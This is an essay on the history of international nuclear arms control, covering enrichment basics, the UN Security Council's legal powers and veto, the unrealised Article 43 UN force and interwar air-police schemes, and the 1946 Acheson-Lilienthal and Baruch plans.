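# Nuclear Weapons as the Model for Restraining Dangerous Technology, and the UN's Power to Enforce Restraint

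## What the UN may legally do about a dangerous technology

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and within a year diplomats at the new United Nations (UN) were arguing over a plan to put the bomb under international control by having a world body own the uranium. They never agreed on it. Over the following decades, governments built a more modest system of treaties, inspectors and sanctions. People who worry about other dangerous technologies, now including artificial intelligence, usually take that system as their model. Its last resort is the UN Security Council, a body of 15 states that can give orders to all UN members. The UN's founders hoped for a great deal from that power, and the cases from Iraq to Iran show how much of it governments have managed to use.

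### Why a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction can grow explosively. About 80 doublings in a millionth of a second will split a kilogram of material and release the energy of 18,000 tons of TNT, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts. The Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs each split roughly a kilogram.

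Very few materials can sustain the chain reaction a nuclear bomb needs. The main fissile materials used in weapons are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and neither occurs in nature in a form fit for a bomb. Mined uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons to keep a chain reaction going, and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can sustain one. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about one percent, so separating them is slow. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The gas near the axis comes out slightly richer in uranium-235, and a chain of hundreds or thousands of machines repeats the step. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5 percent uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, classifies uranium as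 highly enriched from 20 percent upward, because below that level a bomb would be impractically large. Weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over the following days. A reprocessing plant must then separate it from the radioactive spent fuel. A state that wants plutonium for a bomb therefore needs both facilities, and the reprocessing plant is dangerous to run and hard to hide.

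The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, allowing for production losses. The Nagasaki bomb held 6 kilograms of plutonium. Designing a weapon is a lesser obstacle, at least with uranium, because states have built and stockpiled "gun-type" bombs, which fire one piece of enriched uranium into another, without a nuclear test. The IPFM experts regard making the material as the main technical barrier, which is why nearly every attempt at control has focused on uranium and plutonium.

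The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs. The physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) calculates the work involved in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes about 202 SWU from natural uranium. Making it from reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent requires 19.7 kilograms of fuel, which has already taken 7.29 SWU per kilogram to produce, or 143.6 SWU in all. That leaves only 58 SWU, so 71 percent of the work of making bomb material is done while the uranium is still ordinary reactor fuel. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) estimates that about 90 percent is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent enrichment.

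One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which some 2,900 modern centrifuges can supply, while a gun-type bomb needs about 10,000. On Holdren's figures, a plant that fuels a single power station could instead enrich uranium for about 15 such bombs a year, or for twice as many of the implosion type used at Nagasaki, which needs less material. Finding centrifuges therefore does not prove that a weapons programme exists. An inspector also has to establish how far they are enriching the uranium, how much material has gone in and where all of it went.

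### What the Charter allows

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the organisation, on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The Charter therefore contains nothing about atomic weapons or about controlling technology as such. It does grant general powers over war and armaments, which the founders divided very unequally between two bodies.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 11 the Assembly may consider "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments" and make recommendations about them by a two-thirds majority, but states don't have to follow these recommendations. If a question calls for action, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council, and while the Council is dealing with a dispute the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks. The Assembly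 does control the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget and can set up new bodies to study or discuss a subject.

Security Council decisions bind all UN members, who agree under Article 25 of the Charter to "accept and carry out" them. Article 103 makes obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty. The Charter's ban on UN interference in a state's domestic affairs, which would seem to cover a laboratory on the state's own soil, does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace.

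Chapter VII works in stages. Under Article 39 the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 40 lets it call for provisional measures to stop matters getting worse. Under Article 41 it may order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and transport links or breaking off diplomatic relations. If the Council judges that these would fail or have failed, it may take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42.

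The Council is much weaker under Article 26, which deals with arms control as such. With the help of a committee of the permanent members' military chiefs, it is responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments" and submitting them to the member states, which are free to ignore them.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion in finding one. It can act without a particular culprit in mind, as it did in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to set up controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, have disputed the Council's right to make such general rules, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *United Nations Security Council (UNSC)*. Their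 objection has force, since a body of 15 was in effect legislating for everyone. The episode also suggests that the law only loosely limits what the Council may do about a technology, and that the limits that matter come from how the Council votes.

### Nine votes and no veto

A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, and the resolution still passes if it gets nine votes. The ten elected members can also block a resolution without a veto if at least seven of them withhold their votes.

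Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, such as sanctions. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions against itself. The other members cannot change this without its consent, because Article 108 requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment to the Charter.

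For nuclear weapons, this is a very large exemption. The IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 140 metric tons of plutonium in weapons, or available for them, at the beginning of 2025. The five permanent members hold all but a ton or two of it. Less than 8 tons of the roughly 1,240 tons of highly enriched uranium is under international inspection. The Council can lawfully coerce a state over its first bomb's worth of material, but has no workable way to coerce the states that own nearly all the rest.

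Even a resolution that passes may not oblige anyone to do anything. Security Council Report's *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008) reviews decades of resolutions and finds that whether one is binding depends more on its verb than on its heading. "Decides" creates an obligation, while "urges" and "invites" do not. Council members often leave "calls upon" vague because they cannot agree. A 2008 resolution on Iran tightened the binding sanctions but only called on states to inspect Iranian cargoes.

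Lawyers also dispute whether the Council can bind states outside Chapter VII. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that it can, but Britain and France disagreed. The Court seems right, because Article 25 stands outside Chapter VII and delegates at San Francisco voted down a proposal to narrow it. When China resisted invoking Chapter VII against North Korea in 2006, the Council used the words "demands" and "requires" instead, and Britain and Japan treated the resolution as binding. The dispute matters little for enforcement, because sanctions and force need Chapter VII powers on either view.

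### The UN, the IAEA and the treaties

The UN and the IAEA are separate organisations, though news reports often confuse them. Within the UN, only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous agency with its own members and Board of Governors. It reports to the UN but does not take orders from the Secretary-General, and its inspectors work under agreements that individual states have accepted. It can find and report that a state has broken its agreement, but it cannot punish anyone.

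Treaties can also restrain a dangerous technology, but they bind only the states that join them. The most important is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, accepted full inspections only in 1992 and withdrew in 2003. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and a state that leaves the NPT must still carry out Security Council decisions under Article 25 of the Charter.

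The Security Council must therefore decide that there is a threat to the peace before it acts. A breach of the NPT does not oblige it to act, and it could decide that a state posed such a threat even if that state had broken no treaty.

### One violation, from complaint to enforcement

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons, a member of both the UN and the NPT, builds a centrifuge plant inside a mountain without declaring it. The case then has to get through the following stages.

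1. Somebody has to find the plant. Inspectors depend on access, and a government can refuse it. In the early 1990s the IAEA asked several times to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea and never got in. Had the state stayed outside the NPT, there might be no violation to find.

2. Somebody has to complain. The IAEA's Board of Governors can vote to send the case to the Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. If the Board hesitates, any UN member may raise the matter under Article 35, and so may the Secretary-General under Article 99. A complaint is hard to block, but diplomacy can overtake it: after the IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, talks with the United States put the referral on hold.

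3. The Council has to take it up. This is a procedural vote, which needs nine votes and which no permanent member can veto. In the UN's early years members fought over which questions counted as procedural, and in 1949 the Assembly recommended a list of them, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* relates.

4. The Council may want its own investigation under Article 34. Here the veto begins to apply.

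5. It has to find a threat to the peace. A permanent member can veto the finding, and others may shy away from it because of where it leads. In the 1960s members argued for years over whether to apply the phrase to Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority had seized independence from Britain. Some may have feared that sanctions and then demands for force would follow.

6. It has to agree on sanctions, which it can do in the same resolution as the finding. The veto applies again, and so does the bargaining over verbs. Governments must then carry the sanctions out through their own laws, banks and customs posts. A neighbour whose trade suffers has a right under Article 50 to consult the Council about it, and no right to compensation.

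7. If sanctions fail, it has to agree on force, with another chance for a veto. The founders meant the Council to have troops on call under Article 43, but it never received them, so it authorises willing governments to act. As *The Security Council and the Decentralised Military Option* (2009) points out, this departs from the letter of Chapter VII and exposes those governments to the charge of fighting for their own interests. Members wary of such a war take care over the wording. Resolutions on Iran and North Korea from 2006 onward cited Article 41 by number, so that nobody could read permission to use force into them.

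If the case stops at any stage of this process, the Charter leaves other states few lawful grounds for using force. Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and on a plain reading an undeclared centrifuge plant is not an armed attack.

### High modernism, and whether it applies

The political scientist James Scott used the term "high modernism" for the confidence behind the most ambitious schemes of control. *Authoritarian High Modernism*, a chapter of his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes it as an especially strong form of the nineteenth-century belief in scientific and technical progress. High modernists have "supreme self-confidence" about continued progress, control over nature and "the rational design of social order", and they picture experts applying the benefits to every field of life, "usually through the state". Scott says they tend to see politics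 as an obstacle to solutions that specialists have already worked out. His examples include Lenin, the architect Le Corbusier and David Lilienthal, who helped to write the 1946 plan for atomic energy.

Scott blamed disasters on a combination of the ambition to reorder society, a state with unrestrained power to attempt it, and a society too weak to resist, rather than on the belief alone. He also admitted that his portrait of the planners was in one respect "grossly unfair", because many of them were fighting disease, bad housing and vested interests, and everyone now benefits from some of what they did.

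Scott was writing about states, and the UN is not one. Calling its attempts at arms control high modernist is an interpretation that the Charter only partly supports. Article 26 has something of the high-modernist spirit, since it has a committee of military chiefs help plan a system for regulating the world's armaments. But the Security Council has no army or police of its own, any one of five governments can block it, and the states it would discipline have armies with which to resist. Two of Scott's three conditions are therefore missing. If the UN's planners did share the high-modernist faith, one would expect their schemes to fail by never being carried out, unlike the ones Scott studied. The 1946 plan, which Lilienthal helped write, is the obvious place to look for that faith, and the later cases show whether anyone at the UN ever had the power to act on it.

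## The armed force the UN was promised and never received

Before the atomic bomb, the bomber was the weapon people most wanted to put under world control. Many in Britain between the wars expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of aircraft would bomb a country's cities without warning, morale would collapse, and the government would surrender within days or weeks. Few people thought fighters could stop such an attack. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, let each member decide whether to join in military action, so the war might be over before the members had decided.

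One answer was to give the League an air force. In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, the historian Waqar Zaidi traces this idea through British and American politics from the 1920s and calls the outlook behind it "technological internationalism". Its followers wanted an international body, staffed by experts, to own or regulate aeroplanes rather than ban them. The body would bind countries together with air routes and put down aggressors from the air. Britain was already using aircraft to control parts of its empire, and the internationalists hoped to apply the method in Europe. They described this use of force as police work rather than war. Their outlook resembles the confidence in experts that James Scott called high modernism.

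### An air force for the League

The psychologist William McDougall published perhaps the first full scheme for an international air force in 1927, as Holman recounts in *World police for world peace* (2010). McDougall argued that once nations had disbanded their own air forces, even a small international one would be too strong to resist, so nobody would try. The idea soon had respectable backers. France, Spain and other governments took plans for international aviation to the Geneva Disarmament Conference of 1932–33. The Labour Party put an "international air police force" in its 1935 manifesto, and a year later Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for one.

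Philip Noel Baker, a disarmament campaigner and former professor of international relations, worked out the details in 1934. He wanted a single corps of about a thousand aircraft, which the League would recruit, equip and pay. The corps would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. Its chief of staff would come from a country like Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust an officer from a rival. Its bases would also be in small countries, where no powerful government could seize them.

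Noel Baker's force would have fighters but no bombers. Like most people, he doubted that fighters could stop a modern bomber fleet, but he expected that after disarmament the only bombers left would be converted airliners, which the League's fighters would easily outclass. The fighters could also destroy the aerodromes those airliners flew from. If a government kept bombing anyway, the League could convert the rest of the world's airliners and bomb that government's cities until it stopped.

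Airliners were a problem for every plan of this kind because a country with a large civil fleet could turn it into a bomber force. Enrichment plants later posed much the same problem for nuclear inspectors. A committee whose secretary was the editor Jonathan Griffin proposed a corporation called World Airways, which would own all aircraft and aerodromes and draw no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Members of the public would buy shares at the post office. Because the corporation could not insure against war losses, the planners hoped its shareholders would have a financial interest in peace.

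All of this depended on disarmament. By 1937 Germany and Italy clearly would not join, and L. E. O. Charlton, a retired air commodore, estimated that the international force would need to be a third stronger than the largest national one, or about 3,000 aircraft. He was also willing to have the force bomb, and his book ends with a fictional war in which it wrecks Italy's ports and dams, civilians panic and Italy gives in.

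The pacifist Helena Swanwick objected that a government expecting the League to rule against it would have a reason to attack first. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, doubted that any nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. In 1941, when H. G. Wells was still calling for world control of the air, George Orwell agreed that it was desirable but wrote that "not one of the five great military powers would think of submitting".

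Support for a world police force revived as the Allies began to win the war. Zaidi's chapter *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021) finds that the backers had mixed motives. American backers included a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the enlarged aircraft industry, and British backers included people who hoped to police the world jointly with the Americans. Some of the proposals had become more modest. Harold Balfour, a Conservative MP, accepted in 1943 that the world needed a police force, but The Spectator's *World Air Police* quotes him as wanting each country to pledge a share of its own forces instead of creating an international one.

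The UN Charter adopted that form. Article 45 requires members to "hold immediately available national air-force contingents" for joint action. When Australia asked in 1945 why the article mentioned only air forces, the British delegate replied that air forces were the forces a country could send at once.

### What Articles 43 to 47 provide

Under Article 43, every UN member commits to making armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council when it calls for them. This commitment takes effect only through special agreements, which the Council must negotiate with states or groups of states and the states must then ratify. Each agreement specifies the number and type of forces, their required readiness and roughly where they will be stationed.

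Article 44 gives a state that is not on the Council a say in how the Council uses that state's troops. Articles 46 and 47 set up the Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members. It helps the Council plan operations and is responsible for the "strategic direction" of any forces at the Council's disposal. The drafters could not settle who would command those forces in the field and left the question for later.

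The UN would therefore own no aircraft and employ no soldiers. Governments would raise and pay the contingents, and could presumably withhold them if they were willing to break their word. This was still much more than the League had had. Luxembourg's foreign minister said at the San Francisco conference that the League "was born without shield or sword", in a speech collected in *The Expected Combat Role of the United Nations Military Forces* (del Valle, 2021). The delegates generally understood that the new force would fight if other means failed and would not need the consent of the country it entered.

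### The talks of 1946 to 1948

In February 1946 the Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee to work out the principles for a UN armed force. The Committee reported on 30 April 1947 with 41 draft articles, 25 of which had the agreement of all five permanent members. The five wanted the best-trained national units, ready for combat and strong enough to act promptly anywhere in the world. They also agreed to supply most of the troops themselves at first. The Council went through the draft article by article that summer and agreed on only the same 25.

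The worst dispute was over what each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the contributions to be equal in strength and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" ones, so that Britain, for example, could send more ships and fewer troops. Under the Soviet rule, no member could have contributed more of any kind of force than the weakest could match, so if one could spare no aircraft carriers, the UN would have none. But the Soviet Union had some reason to object to the alternative, because its rivals might have supplied most of the ships and long-range aircraft. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, describes this as the disagreement the powers could not resolve.

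The Soviet Union also objected to stationing contingents at overseas bases, which it thought would help its rivals encircle it. It wanted a deadline for troops to go home once an operation ended. Supply, command and rights of passage also remained in dispute.

By the end of July 1947, all five powers had submitted estimates of the total force needed. The American estimate was the largest, at 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, while the Soviet estimate was 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. The American delegate wanted a force that could strike quickly at long range. The Soviet delegate thought a fairly small force would be enough, especially since the General Assembly had just called for general disarmament.

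This exposed a circular problem that Noel Baker's plan also had. Australia told the Council that governments would not disarm until the UN could protect them. Poland pointed out that unless they disarmed, the UN would need a very large force to have any effect. Belgium, Brazil and China objected that the draft made no adequate provision for aggression by a permanent member, an objection that no force, however large, would have answered.

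A subcommittee tried to reconcile the estimates and reported in December 1947. Vasiliev, the Soviet general who chaired the Military Staff Committee, informed the Council in his *Letter dated 2 July 1948* that the Committee could make no more progress until the Council settled the disputed principles. The Council never settled them. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement, and in 1997 the Council dropped the subject from its list of pending business, according to the United Nations' record of its practice.

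The Military Staff Committee still exists. Its rules require it to meet at least every two weeks, and it held 33 meetings in 2023, mostly to review peacekeeping missions. In 1994 the Australian delegate complained to the General Assembly that the account of the Committee's work in the Council's annual report was identical to the previous year's.

### Korea and the Uniting for Peace resolution

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council had no troops to send. It could respond only because the Soviet Union was not there to cast a veto. The Soviets had been boycotting meetings since January to protest the Council's refusal to give China's seat to the new communist government in Beijing. On 27 June the Council recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. The resolution cited no article of the Charter and, as a recommendation, did not oblige any member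 to fight. In July the Council asked the United States to appoint a commander, and the American-led coalition fought under the UN flag.

The Soviet delegate returned in August and could again veto Council action. The United States and its allies then turned to the General Assembly, where they had a comfortable majority. In November the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. For a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, these may include armed force. A majority of UN members can call the session, and so can the Council, by a procedural vote that cannot be vetoed.

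The resolution lets the Assembly recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but it does not give the Assembly the Council's power to bind members. It also urged members to keep units trained and ready for UN service. This was in effect a request for Article 43 contingents without the agreements, and it had little success. The resolution's procedure was more useful in 1956, when Britain and France used their vetoes to block the Council during their attack on Egypt. The Assembly met in emergency session and created the first UN peacekeeping force.

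### Resolution 678 and the authorisation of willing states

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and the permanent members were, unusually, prepared to work together. The Council first imposed sanctions. In Resolution 665 it then asked the states whose navies were enforcing them to coordinate through the Military Staff Committee "as appropriate". This was the nearest the Committee came to the role the Charter gave it. In November the Council passed Resolution 678, which authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. The resolution did not mention the Committee, and the United States had opposed putting the coalition under the Committee. American commanders ran the war, and the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

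Such an authorisation legalises a use of force that the Charter would otherwise forbid. This helps a good deal when a government needs allies, bases or votes at home, but it doesn't supply soldiers. The Council usually doesn't specify who will take part, so states have to volunteer. After it authorised a security mission for Haiti in October 2023, almost nine months passed before the first Kenyan police arrived.

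The Council also does not command the forces it authorises, and it may find them hard to stop. Unless it sets an end date, it needs a new resolution to withdraw permission, and any permanent member fighting in the coalition can veto that resolution. States can still cite an old permission after its original purpose has passed. For example, the United States and Britain cited Resolution 678 as part of their legal case for invading Iraq in 2003, though many lawyers rejected their reading of it.

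Levin counts only three full-scale enforcement operations by the Council, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. In Libya, the Council authorised force to protect civilians in 2011, with five members abstaining. The count is narrow because it leaves out the multinational forces that the Council authorised in places such as Somalia and East Timor during the 1990s.

States sometimes choose not to act even when they don't need the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and its allies chose not to fight for Ukraine against Russia, although, as Johnstone points out in *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, they could lawfully have done so in collective self-defence and a Russian veto could not have prevented it.

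Peacekeeping also relies on volunteers, but peacekeepers normally enter with the consent of the parties to a conflict, often to watch over a ceasefire, and use force mainly to defend themselves and their mandate. The Charter does not mention them. UN officials in the Secretariat manage the missions, and the countries that send troops usually have no vote on their use. In July 2024, none of the seven largest contributors sat on the Council. Peacekeeping has at times resembled enforcement. Dorn (2014) describes peacekeepers flying fighter jets and bombers in the Congo between 1961 and 1963, which is the closest the UN has come to the air force in the 1930s plans. But a mission that depends on consent is of little use against a government that wants to keep foreigners out of a hidden weapons plant.

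### Did the Cold War kill a workable design?

Del Valle blames the Cold War for stalling a project on which the five powers had made real progress. The record of 1947 gives this view some support. The powers had agreed on more than half the draft, and all of them assumed that their own armies would form the core of the force. Their disputes over equality and bases reflected that they had begun to see one another as enemies.

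The force did not appear in the 1990s either, which suggests that the Cold War had not been the only obstacle. In a 1992 report, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali urged the Council to open negotiations under Article 43, arguing that the old political obstacles should no longer prevail. Russia, once the main objector, was now the most supportive of the permanent members, while the United States and Britain were reluctant. The Council's formal response to the report did not address the suggestion.

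The veto already ensured that the Council could not send the force against any of its five permanent members, so the rival explanation, that great powers would never have armed a body able to act against their interests, is too simple. Johnstone argues that the founders designed the Council to enable the permanent members to use force together, never to restrain them. In 1947 the Soviet Union feared having its rivals' troops on nearby bases under a UN flag, and in 1990 the United States did not want to share command of its own army. The historian Jonathan Soffer, whom Levin cites, also stresses that states are reluctant to give up control of their forces.

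With that amendment, the second explanation fits the evidence better. The Cold War wrecked the talks of 1947, but a power strong enough to lead a coalition had little reason to revive them. It already had the troops, and it could ask the UN for authorisation when it wanted it. A standing agreement would mainly have given other governments a say in what it did. Small states had the most to gain but few forces to offer.

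In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch asked the UN to punish violators of a new atomic treaty and to allow no veto over the punishment. The military talks had barely begun, and the Security Council had no force to carry out such punishment.

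## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under UN ownership

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, passed without a dissenting vote on 24 January 1946, set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to deal with the atomic bomb. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada. The Commission had the power only to recommend ways of sharing basic science among all nations, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, ridding national armouries of atomic weapons, and protecting states that kept the rules from violators.

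The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had agreed on the text in Moscow a month earlier. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, the Soviet Union wanted the Commission to answer to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The United States wanted the work to proceed "by separate stages", so it would not have to hand over its secrets at the start. The text included both provisions, and the two governments spent the next three years arguing over the veto and the stages.

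The idea of international control was older than the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took it to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr warned of a postwar arms race and wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe note that he gave no details about verification, stages or existing weapons. Neither leader took his advice. In September 1944 two senior American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested international inspection. By November 1945 Bush had a plan to exchange scientific information first, then begin UN inspection, and finally convert American bombs to peaceful uses.

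Inspection was therefore the leading idea when Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to chair a committee on American policy in January 1946. Its members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They toured the bomb plants, worked almost full time for seven weeks, and in March delivered what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

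### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues set out to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. They reasoned that making reactor fuel overlaps with making bomb material, so finding a plant would not reveal its owner's purpose. Someone would have to watch every stage from the mine onward, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough.

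A single enrichment plant of the type at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need about 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters, they would have to keep track of where scientists worked, and perhaps of students too. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Yet the inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

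The consultants gave most weight to the argument that rivalry between states would undermine inspection. If two hostile states both run plutonium reactors lawfully and promise not to make bombs, neither can be sure that the other is keeping its promise. Each therefore has a reason to prepare in secret as a precaution, and a strong motive to deceive inspectors, however many there are.

The 1946 plan would have allowed only an international body to mine uranium. If nations could mine it for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to determine what each mine was for. Under the plan, a mine opened by anyone else would itself be an offence and a "red light", so nobody would have to wait to see where the ore went. The same reasoning applied to reactors and enrichment plants.

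### What the Authority would own

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material once some uranium is available. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants, and reactors that made plutonium. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, so that nobody could get ahead of it. The scheme resembled the interwar plan for a World Airways corporation that would own every aeroplane, though the atomic industry was much smaller.

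The Acheson–Lilienthal Report limited the Authority's ownership to dangerous activities, which it defined as those that helped to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. Everything else could stay in national or private hands under licence. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers freely. Universities could run small research reactors, which held too little fuel for a bomb and made too little plutonium to matter.

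Large power reactors were a borderline case. The consultants would count them as safe if the Authority supplied specially treated fuel, approved the design, and made sure that nobody could insert uranium or thorium to breed new bomb material. A government that seized the fuel from such a reactor would need perhaps two or three years to make a few weapons from it. But only the dangerous plants could produce that fuel, and they would generate about as much power as the safe ones. About half of a large atomic power industry would therefore belong to the Authority permanently.

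Under this scheme the Authority would do most of its inspecting in the course of other work. Its geologists would survey the world's ores, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice and would notice anything odd. If the Authority suspected a secret plant in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this raised "a host of questions", and an obvious one is what would happen if the government refused. They were counting on the size of a bomb programme, from mine to weapon, to make it impossible to hide.

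### Spreading the plants, and treating the fuel

A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants expected any UN guard to be "little more than a token" and did not think it could prevent this. They proposed spreading the mines, plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had a decisive share. A seizure would then be an unmistakable warning, and the other powers could take over similar plants within their own borders and start making bombs too.

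If the plan failed, countries would therefore enter an arms race from a roughly equal start, with some months' notice. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the plan to the UN, put the notice at 12 months, or less if the government breaking the agreement had prepared in secret. That was better than a surprise attack, but the plan also meant building reactors and enrichment plants in countries that had never had them. The host governments would have gained trained workers and plants they would have been strongly tempted to seize.

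The consultants hoped to lengthen the warning by "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope, or variant, of the same element. Ordinary chemical processes could not remove it. The mixture would still run a reactor but would supposedly be useless in a bomb.

Newspaper readers got the impression that science had found a way to make atomic energy harmless. Within two weeks of publication, Groves had gathered a dozen experts from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, to correct that impression. Their statement, which the State Department released with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), explained that in some cases denatured material could still be used to make a bomb, though a weaker one. A state would probably need one to three years to build plants to reverse the process and treat enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it would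 need only months.

Even this was too hopeful. Wu found in 1972 that nobody had yet shown that denaturing worked in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe call it technically impossible, which is fair for plutonium, since heavier plutonium isotopes make a bomb harder to design but do not prevent one. It is too strong for uranium, because ordinary reactor fuel is denatured in this sense and cannot be used in a bomb, though a state with centrifuges can enrich it further. The uranium-238 added to denature the fuel would also have produced plutonium in the reactor, which the consultants' "safe" reactors were not supposed to do.

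### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, to present the American plan at the UN. Truman needed someone the Senate trusted, and the chairman of its foreign relations committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals. He brought in bankers and a mining engineer as advisers. The consultants declined to serve under him, partly to stay free to criticise him.

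The mining engineer doubted that any agency could manage all the world's uranium mines, and mining executives lobbied against international ownership. Baruch therefore replaced ownership of the ore in the ground with the vaguer "dominion", which left room for private and national mines under the Authority's supervision. This weakened the consultants' best idea, because once nations could lawfully run some mines, inspectors would again have to find out where the ore was going.

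Baruch's larger change was to add punishment. The consultants had left it out because they considered it a political question beyond their competence, and Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device. Baruch thought the public would feel cheated by a warning without punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who illegally held a bomb or bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants or wilfully obstructed its work. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

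The delegates applauded, but many of them privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The American government had itself insisted on a veto a year earlier, because it would not let the UN order American troops into action without American consent. Giving up the veto would also have achieved little. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, the only effective punishment would have been war, and the United States did not need a vote in the Council to threaten that. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore regard the veto as probably worthless strategically. Acheson and Lilienthal had both opposed Baruch's penalties, and they seem to have been right, because the demand gave the Soviet delegation an easy target and would not have improved security.

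### Gromyko's answer and the order of steps

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a three-page treaty on atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would promise never to make or use atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect, and pass laws to punish violators. A committee would then work out how to check compliance. Gromyko refused to change the veto. When critics complained that he was leaving enforcement to the violators' own courts, he answered that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Atomic Energy Control*. He added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

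The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of the steps toward it, and either order would have required one of them to take nearly all of the early risk.

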